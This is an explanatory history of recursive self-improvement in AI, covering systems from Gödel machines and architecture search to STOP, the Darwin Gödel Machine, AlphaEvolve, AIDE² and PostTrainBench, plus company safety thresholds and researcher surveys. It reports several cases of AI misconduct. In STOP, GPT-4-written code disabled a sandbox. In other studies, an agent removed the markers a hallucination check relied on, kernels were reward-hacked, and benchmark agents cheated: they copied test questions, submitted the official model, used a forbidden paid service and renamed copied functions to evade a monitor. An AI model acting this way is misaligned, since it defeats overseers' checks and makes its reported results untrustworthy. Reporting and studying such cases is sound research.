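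This argument holds whatever b is, so an AI that could prove its own axioms trustworthy in general could "prove" that any action was safe, including a catastrophic one. A Gödel machine seems to face the same problem if it tries to replace its proof searcher with another that uses the same axioms.

The AI can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. For example, it might start with ten extra assumptions, each stating that the axioms and assumptions before it are reliable. It could then approve a successor with nine, which could approve one with eight, and so on until none were left after ten rewrites. Each version might be faster than the last, but it could prove less.

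The obstacle applies to agents that require certainty before they act, and no working AI system has ever chosen its actions that way. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would pass on their properties to their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches some conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would do so.

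### Search and measurement

Machine learning researchers used a much simpler standard, measuring how well a system did on data it hadn't been trained on. From 2016, some of them automated parts of their own work by having a computer try many designs and keep the ones that scored best.

One of these parts was the optimizer, the rule that sets how much each of a neural network's weights changes during training. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network does, and training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce its errors. People had normally designed optimizers by hand. In *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small neural network instead. They had it train other networks, and adjusted its own weights to reduce the total of those networks' errors over the course of training. On problems similar to those it had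 been trained on, such as training small networks to recognise handwritten digits, it reduced errors faster than the standard rules. But it failed when the researchers changed the mathematical function inside the units of the network it was training. Ord counts this work as a minor example of automating AI research.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google automated the design of neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they described a system in which a controller network specified a new network layer by layer. The system trained each new network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured its accuracy on photographs not used in training. It then adjusted the controller to propose more designs like the successful ones. The search tested 12,800 designs and used 800 graphics processors for 28 days, equivalent to about 61 years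 on a single processor. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the closest comparable network designed by people. Another human-designed network had already achieved an error rate of 3.46%.

Architecture search still relied on layers and a training method that people had invented. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google removed most of these human-designed parts. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the answers. The programs started empty and could use only basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two numbers or a matrix and a vector. At each step the system picked a few programs from a population, copied the best, made a random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program. For some tasks, the researchers estimated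 that only about one program in 10¹² was good. The search still rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, along with several refinements that had taken people years to find. On tasks that required telling two kinds of image apart, its best program was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple neural network designed by hand.

None of these systems could show in advance why a change would help. Because they didn't require proof, they could find improvements that a Gödel machine would have had to reject, but they needed an enormous number of trials, and a good score could still be due to luck. When researchers later returned to programs that rewrite their own code, they still judged changes by testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named partly after Schmidhuber's machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they are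 useful.

### Why the gains did not feed back

EURISKO had at least worked on its own rules, while the later systems improved something other than themselves. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer. Zoph and Le also used their controller to design a new component for networks that process text, which beat the standard component at predicting English. But the controller, itself a network of this type, kept the standard component. The programs that AutoML-Zero produced could classify images but could not propose changes to other programs. In each case people had designed the search, and its success did not make it better at searching.

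A partial exception came in 2021, when Luke Metz and colleagues at Google started with a population of randomly initialized learned optimizers and had them train one another. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimizers got better at training. This was positive feedback, but it applied only to the rule for adjusting weights. The researchers still chose the optimizers' structure, the practice problems and the method for picking winners.

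Even when a program improves itself, the gains may be too small to keep the process going. In *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time it saves to look for more improvements. If it finds them in proportion to its speed, the next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain never exceeds 25%.

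The image classifiers produced by architecture search could not contribute even this much to their successors, because recognising photographs more accurately doesn't help with designing a network. For the improvement to become recursive, the search had to produce a system that could do some of the searching itself, which in practice meant one that could write code.

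## Language-model systems that improve their own code and training

AutoML-Zero had to test enormous numbers of programs because it changed them at random. Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text and code, can propose much better changes. Given a program, a description of the goal and a record of what went wrong last time, a model can write a change that will probably run and might help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automating the design of optimizers, describes Evolution through Large Models as an early system that used a model trained on code to make the mutations in an evolutionary search.

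Self-improving systems built on language models follow nearly the same procedure as earlier ones. The system proposes a change, runs the new version, and keeps it if it scores better. A language model makes the proposals much better but doesn't improve the scoring, so these systems work best on problems where a computer can score the result. Testing a change often takes more resources than proposing it. The systems differ mainly in what they can change. Some rewrite only their scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Others work on the code that trains new models, on whole research papers, or on the agent that does the research.

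### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a piece of code, so the researchers gave it to itself. They wrote one round as:

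Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model, Iₜ₋₁ is the current improver and û is the score for improvers. To calculate û, the system runs an improver on some practice problems and averages the scores of its solutions. The current improver uses this score to rewrite its own code, and the new version does the rewriting in the next round.

The practice problem was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that says whether a hidden selection of the positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings correctly. When the language model rewrote the improver, it received the improver's code and a general description of the scoring, but not the puzzle.

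With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. The score also fell with the open model Mixtral, but more slowly, because many of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation. GPT-3.5 had started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%. Its ideas were often sensible, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its edits, such as replacing bits of text at random, did little damage to a short puzzle solution but broke the improver, the program that had to carry out the next round.

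The same loop therefore raised performance with one model and lowered it with another. This resembles the threshold in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, but a few rounds of improvement with GPT-4 don't show whether the gains would have kept growing. Zelikman and colleagues warned that a better improver isn't necessarily better at improving itself, and that performance in individual runs could fall as well as rise.

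After four rounds of practice on the parity puzzle, one improver beat the original on all five new problems the researchers tried. Its score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 came up with several well-known search methods, including keeping a list of the best solutions so far and developing each further. Researchers published some scaffolds of this kind only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

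Like EURISKO, the system found loopholes. The researchers had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements to the original improver, and 0.42% of them disabled a sandbox that restricted what the code could do. In the accompanying comments, GPT-4 typically gave efficiency as the reason, and a written warning didn't reduce the rate. In another case, a mistake in the scoring code let a program achieve an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. The researchers stressed that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

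### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A single improver can get stuck if it makes a bad change to itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, avoided this by keeping an archive of versions. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and the other for editing files. Each step works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
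2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to:

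1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 for an agent that scores only 20% but has no children. The system therefore spends some of its effort on weak agents in case their descendants score higher. Two ancestors of its best agent had scored worse than their own parents.

The researchers ran the system for 80 steps on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, close to the 51.0% scored by a leading open-source agent designed by people on the same tasks. The changes were fairly ordinary. The original editing tool could only view or replace whole files, and a later version could view selected lines and replace a short piece of text. Other versions made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best.

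On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks exaggerated the gain by almost half, and the SWE-bench result may be somewhat high for the same reason. In a side experiment on reducing hallucinations, one agent raised its score by removing the markers the check relied on.

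Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from the system's ability to improve itself. They ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, always did the rewriting. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the 30-point gain didn't require recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that improved agents were better at producing further improvements, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the restricted runs cost about $10,000. A version without an archive reached only 23.0%, so keeping old versions mattered more than self-improvement.

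The improvements from the SWE-bench run helped other models more than those from the Polyglot run. The best SWE-bench agent, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on that benchmark. The Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the two Claude models' scores by little more than one percentage point. Some of its changes had probably compensated for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

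Later systems changed how the archive works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This can help because a mediocre agent's descendants might do better than those of a stronger programmer. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

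### Improving parts of the training process

Language-model systems can help train new models as well as improve the scaffolds around existing ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved some of the code used to train Google's Gemini models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that an engineer gives the system instructions, starting code and a program that scores the results. Gemini models then suggest changes, and the system runs the new programs and adds the best correct ones to a database, which later suggestions build on.

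One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small routine that runs on the chip and does a calculation the larger program needs repeatedly. This kernel multiplied large matrices by dividing the work into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the change made the kernel 23% faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

The two figures are consistent because the kernel was only a small part of the training. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of the time it took before, so it saves 19% of its own running time. For that to be 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of the training time. In a training run that would otherwise last 100 days:

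| | Kernel | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.3 days | 94.7 days | 100 days |
| After a 23% speed-up | 4.3 days | 94.7 days | 99 days |
| After a second 23% speed-up | 3.5 days | 94.7 days | 98.2 days |
| If the kernel took no time | 0 days | 94.7 days | 94.7 days |

Each further speed-up of the same routine saves less time than the last, and even a kernel that ran instantly would save only 5.3 days. To cut training time by 10%, AlphaEvolve would have to find 23% speed-ups in routines that together account for more than half of training time. This is a real example of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. A large speed-up in one routine is therefore a poor guide to how much faster AI development as a whole is getting.

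VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* described the kernel as an example of AlphaEvolve improving the systems that power it. That is true, since Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, but the feedback is weak. A 1% saving lets Google train the next Gemini slightly longer at the same cost, which would hardly make the model better at designing kernels. The effect on engineers could matter more. Kernel work that had taken experts weeks now took days of automated experiments, freeing the experts for other work.

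AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, another routine that many language models rely on, by up to 32.5%. According to Google Cloud, it found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Such savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but none comes close to doubling the speed of AI research.

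In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a much smaller project that anyone with one suitable graphics processor can run. A coding agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the edit if the result is better and otherwise returns to the previous version. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this repeated editing of the same code the simplest kind of search. Ord includes autoresearch among his early examples of AI partly automating AI research.

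Short experiments let the agent try many ideas overnight, but they favour changes that help early in training. A setting that helps a model learn quickly in the first five minutes might make it worse after a month of training. The agent also proposes edits for training a separate model, so the agent itself does not become more capable overnight.

### Writing whole papers

The systems above start with a goal that someone has already defined as a score. Researchers at Sakana AI and several universities developed The AI Scientist, which covers more of the research process. It comes up with an idea, writes and runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. *Nature* published the team's account of the system in March 2026.

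In 2025 the team submitted three papers produced by the second version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One paper received scores above the average needed for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as planned. Workshops usually accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference and often take preliminary work, so this peer review was a more modest test than publication in *Nature* might suggest. *Nature*'s referees separately assessed the researchers' account of the system.

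This is good evidence that a computer can produce an acceptable workshop paper from start to finish. It is weaker evidence that the system can do research that others will use. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies in which research ideas from language models seemed more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrank once people carried out the ideas. They also cite accounts of automated research in which systems drifted from the original plan or declared success too early.

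The AI Scientist's whole process can be automatic without being recursive, because a finished paper doesn't make the system any better at writing the next one. For that, someone would have to read the paper, decide that the finding was sound and build it into the system.

### A research agent that rewrites another

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to connect the two. Their system, AIDE², has one research agent rewrite the code of another and tests whether the new version is better at research.

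The agent under test receives a piece of code, a way of measuring it and a fixed amount of money to spend. It tries different changes and submits one solution. The system grades this solution on data the agent never sees, then averages the grades over many tasks. Some tasks involve training machine learning models, some are programming-contest problems, and others involve improving the scaffolds of other AI systems. A second agent reads the earlier versions of the first agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The system keeps the rewrite only if its average grade beats the best so far.

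Every version has the same budget, so none can raise its grade just by using more resources. The private data matters too, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the results the agents could see, but not on the private ones.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, which beat the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two other runs, the system kept only two and four rewrites, but its grades also improved.

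The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so it could use most of its budget on variations of one idea. It also put the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts, and sometimes a prompt became too long for the language model and ended the run. The final agent switches between five strategies and gives the model a short summary of past attempts instead. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were eventually about 50 times shorter than the original agent's. Weco had made the original agent by stripping down an older product, so some of these improvements were probably easier to find than improvements to a mature system would be.

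Not every accepted change helped. The final agent includes a rule meant to keep it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the agent's decisions, they found that the rule had never changed any of them.

#### Whether the gains grew or shrank

The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first five took 47 steps and the last two took another 38. The researchers also tested three of the versions, along with Weco's own agent, on four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites:

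| Benchmark | Original agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest problems, contest score | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine learning competitions, average percentile | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research code, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting, gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

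Later rounds gained less than earlier ones on all four benchmarks. On ALE-Bench the score rose by 177 points up to step 47 and by 77 after that. On FML-Bench almost all of the gain came in the first half, and on the other two the later agent did very slightly worse. There was no sign of acceleration, though this is only one run and the small differences could be due to chance.

The gains transferred to new tasks. The weather result is the most striking because none of the tasks used to choose the rewrites involved forecasting or physics. The comparison with Weco's own agent is less impressive because the original agent already scored slightly higher than Weco's on ALE-Bench, and the final agent's lead on FML-Bench was much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

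The final agent's scaffold also helped some other models. With this scaffold and a larger budget, Google's inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original scaffold. But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5. A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model, but a strong model may gain less from it.

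Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a kernel as a hack if it crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The original agent produced hacks in 21 of 38 cases. The final agent still produced them in 12, although nobody had selected for this improvement.

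#### The ignition test

Weco's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites during the eight-day run, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version was the starting code for the next round, but the improved agents never did the rewriting, so their improvements could not make it better. In this respect the run was less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

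The researchers therefore ran what they called an ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 rewrite its own code for 50 steps. For comparison, they had Weco's agent rewrite the same starting code for the same number of steps. They ran each setup three times.

The runs ended with average grades of 0.780 when the improved agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when Weco's agent did. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's, but three runs each were too few to tell whether this was luck. The researchers called the result inconclusive and said that more runs would be too expensive.

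They regard this test as the one that matters for acceleration, because diminishing returns can turn into increasing ones only if each agent is better than its predecessor at making improvements. The results showed no clear sign of that. All these runs also ended near the original run's 0.778, which may mean that this kind of scaffold was approaching a limit on these tasks.

### What people still fix

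Each system can change something that earlier programs couldn't, but people still decide much of what happens around it.

| System | What it can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The code of the improver | The language model, practice problems and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working procedure | The language models, coding tasks and rules for choosing parents |
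| AlphaEvolve | The code an engineer gives it | The problem, starting code and scoring program |
| Autoresearch | The training code of a small model | The model that proposes edits, its instructions and the measure of success |
| AI Scientist | The idea, experiments and text of a paper | The language models and the overall procedure |
| AIDE² | A research agent's search, memory and checks | The language models, the agent that does the rewriting, the tasks and the grading rule |

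None of these systems changes the weights of the language model that proposes its improvements. AlphaEvolve comes closest, since its kernel helps train later Gemini models, but Google's engineers still run the training. Zhang and colleagues would like future agents to rewrite their own training code, but left this out because training a large model is so expensive. An agent that had to train a new model to test each idea could try far fewer ideas than one that only edits its tools.

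People usually keep the scoring separate from the system being improved, for the same reason that Lenat protected part of EURISKO, but the separation isn't always complete. In AIDE², one task's scoring script marked every test as failed whenever one crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The repair was useful, and the researchers could read what the agent had done, but the agent could still affect the code that graded it. Part of its higher score may have come from the repaired script, so the four outside benchmarks are better evidence of improvement.

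People also chose the problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could develop new tasks along with new agents. This would free it from a single goal but make it harder to tell whether each generation was better than the last.

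## How a forum question became a research programme

The engineers who built these systems could measure whether one agent beat another on a set of tasks. The forum debaters had asked broader questions about how quickly AI research advances, how much of it a machine could do, and whether it would speed up if machines did it. Between 2013 and 2026, these questions spread from comment threads to datasets, tests, company policies and academic conferences, with help from some of the original debaters.

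### Paying for data

In 2013, Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and MIRI published "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", a report it had commissioned from the researcher Katja Grace. Grace collected records of how fast programs had improved in areas such as chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as those from better hardware, and they mostly came in small steps.

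Both sides could cite this result. If algorithms matter almost as much as chips, AI could improve a great deal without more chips, as Yudkowsky expected. But the progress had come in small steps, as Hanson expected. Humans had made the improvements in all six areas, so the records couldn't show what would happen once AI took over the work.

Grace and Christiano started AI Impacts the following year to collect more evidence of this kind, including surveys of machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, paid for much of the work that followed and employed Tom Davidson while he built his takeoff model. Epoch AI, a research group that began in 2022, made data collection its ongoing work. By 2024 its researchers had estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, the kind of figure Hanson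 and Yudkowsky had lacked when they argued about the rate of progress in AI software.

### Testing agents on AI research

Christiano also helped start work on testing AI systems. In April 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. A year later METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks, such as making a kernel run faster. METR gave the tasks to both AI agents and human experts, with access to the same kind of hardware.

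With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the humans scored about twice as high. An agent could write and test many ideas in the time a person took to read the code, but people made better use of additional hours.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in *PaperBench* (2025), which tested how well agents could replicate published AI research. OpenAI's o1 model led at first, but human researchers overtook it after 24 hours of work. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) used unsolved research problems, and the best agent achieved only 9.3% of the improvement that humans had made over a baseline. Giving agents good ideas from human researchers didn't reliably help, so coming up with ideas wasn't their only weakness.

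These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to 2026. It tested whether agents could do post-training, one important part of an AI company's work, from start to finish. Post-training turns a base model, which has learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions.

Each agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. It gets no starter code or training data. It has to find or make the data, choose a training method, fix its own bugs and submit a trained model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice.

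The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to:

1/(official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the developer's own post-trained version of the base model. With these weights, the overall score also gives the average share of the gap between base and official models that an agent closed. The base models score 7.5 and the official ones 51.1, so an agent that scores 23.2 has closed (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap.

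*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer scores and the results of its own system, which organises several agents around the open model GLM-5.2. The table combines both sets of results.

| Method | Overall score | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Base models with a few worked examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
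| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official models | 51.1 | 100% |

The improvement within a year is large, but the early gains were fairly easy. A base model often gives the right answer in the wrong format, so a few worked examples raise its score to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 just by training the models to follow instructions, so scores above that are better evidence of skill.

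The results behind the average also vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 111% of the gap in function calling but only 21% in competition mathematics. An agent can beat an official model on one benchmark because it trains the model only for that benchmark, while the company wanted a model that could do many things. The company also used far more computing power. These results therefore show that agents can do focused post-training, but not that they can produce a good general assistant.

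The agents mostly used familiar methods. Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude-based agents added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, always as a later stage. TrainExplorer does better partly because it gives its agents a library of more than 300 papers on training methods. It changed strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the same language model, Claude Code scored 31.7, about seven points below TrainExplorer, so the gain came from better organisation, which human researchers designed.

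Most agents in the original tests also stopped well before the ten hours were over. According to a PostTrainBench leaderboard note cited in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a person told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. In that study's own experiments, one agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed its solution again, although it had 110 hours left. Extra time therefore still seems to help people more than agents, as in RE-Bench, though today's agents can do much more before they get stuck.

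#### Cheating on the test

The rules forbade agents from training on the benchmark questions or submitting someone else's model. A separate language model checked each run for cheating, and runs that broke the rules received the base model's score. In one round of checks, it flagged 23 cases. One agent copied benchmark questions and called them synthetic examples. Another repeatedly failed to train a model and submitted the official one, admitting this in a code comment.

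After two and a half hours, a GPT-5.1 agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At about hour seven, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model. EURISKO's heuristics had exploited the program's scoring in much the same way, but these agents had written instructions not to cheat.

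Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so the evidence for a general link is weak. Their concern about catching such behaviour is better founded, because one Opus 4.6 run added a suffix to the names of copied test functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

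#### Closing the loop

PostTrainBench doesn't test recursive self-improvement, because the agents train small models that have no part in training the next agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to use agents' post-training work to train later agents. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks, records how agents carry them out and uses the records to train a model to do post-training. If this works well, an agent's successful experiments could help make the next agent a better experimenter.

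Rank and most of his colleagues work at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, and did not come from the forum organisations. But Epoch AI now tracks their leaderboard on its *PostTrainBench* page. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the benchmark in his newsletter and predicted in *ImportAI 449* that within two years AI models would be able to find an open model and improve it for a chosen task without help.

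### Writing it into company policy

A testable capability can also serve as a threshold. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that AI developers have identified accelerating AI research as a key capability to monitor. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all included this capability in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. They revise these documents often, so the wording below may have changed.

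- **Anthropic:** Its Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025 set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. A higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which models improve.
- **OpenAI:** Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "High" threshold at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model would reach "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.
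- **Google DeepMind:** Its Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, covered AI that substantially accelerates AI progress. It also covered AI that could replace any Google team working on AI, at about the same cost.

Some of these thresholds concern the work an AI can do, and others concern its effect on the pace of progress. An AI might replace an entry-level researcher without making progress much faster if the laboratory lacks the computing power to test the extra ideas. Progress might also speed up because a company bought more chips, with AI contributing little. Companies can more easily test what work a model can do before they start using it. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it concluded that the model could not yet automate an entry-level researcher's job, though it sped up particular tasks. The effect on progress is closer to what the forum debaters worried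 about, but a company can observe it only after the acceleration has begun.

### From a danger to a goal

The companies are also trying to build the capability covered by these policies. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the intern in September 2026, describing it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks.

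Fortune also found that leading AI companies disagree about whether recursive self-improvement must be fully autonomous. If it doesn't have to be, they reached the goal long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said the companies had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

New companies adopted the goal too. In 2025 Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence to have AI design better chips for AI. Weco AI, which developed AIDE², works on using AI to improve AI software.

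In April 2026 the subject also reached ICLR, one of the leading machine learning conferences. Foom, a magazine named after the forum slang, reported that a workshop there would be the first formal one devoted to recursive self-improvement. The organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that it was "completely wild and crazy" that such research was happening at all. He also complained that researchers were treating it like an obscure mathematical problem and not taking its effects on society seriously. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, replied that the organisers could have emphasised safety more clearly, but that the field was at an early stage and they wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

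Zhuge's answer would have sounded strange on the forums, where people usually discussed self-improvement mainly because of its dangers. The organisers saw self-improvement as a set of techniques, with safety as one possible topic.

### Whether practice came from the forums

Most of the available engineering papers do not cite the forum argument, as they probably would if the engineers had taken it up and started to build what it described. In its discussion of earlier work, *PostTrainBench* cites the AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine, METR's tests and an Epoch AI interview study, but not Good, Schmidhuber or Yudkowsky. *TrainExplorer* has a paragraph on recursive self-improvement that cites only other recent papers.

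*TrainExplorer* cites a policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), for a definition of "recursive self-improvement". The policy paper cites Good and Turing but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson or Schmidhuber, so engineers are using Yudkowsky's term without mentioning where it came from.

Researchers mostly compare their work with other programs. To show that Weco's human-designed agent was a strong baseline, Srikanth and colleagues compared it with six others, including autoresearch and two versions of the AI Scientist. It scored higher than all six, though the differences between the leading agents were small compared with the uncertainty.

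Schmidhuber has a better claim to have influenced the engineering work, since the Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name and basic idea from him. The name of Gödel Forest, one of the newer systems tested on PostTrainBench, also refers to his academic design from 2003. But that design had little to do with the forums, and the engineering method came from evolutionary search and automated machine learning.

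These few bibliographies fit the rest of the history, though they are a small sample and people can be influenced by an idea without citing it. The engineering developed alongside the forums and would probably have happened without them once language models could write code. The forums had much more influence on measurement. MIRI paid for Grace's data, Christiano founded the organisation that METR came from, and people from the same circles built the models of takeoff. Companies later based thresholds on the question the forums had debated, and the engineers who build self-improving agents now cite METR and Epoch AI.

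### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines how seriously researchers take recursive self-improvement. Krueger is the researcher who called work on it "wild and crazy". The three researchers invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, mostly for 40–60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

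Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other risks worse, and seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Seventeen also expected roughly the same path, with AI first helping with programming, then taking over parts of research, and eventually doing all of it.

Semafor reported a figure of 23 out of 25, which is stronger than the study's own wording that only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main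 difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, much as Salvaggio later argued.

#### Company staff and academics

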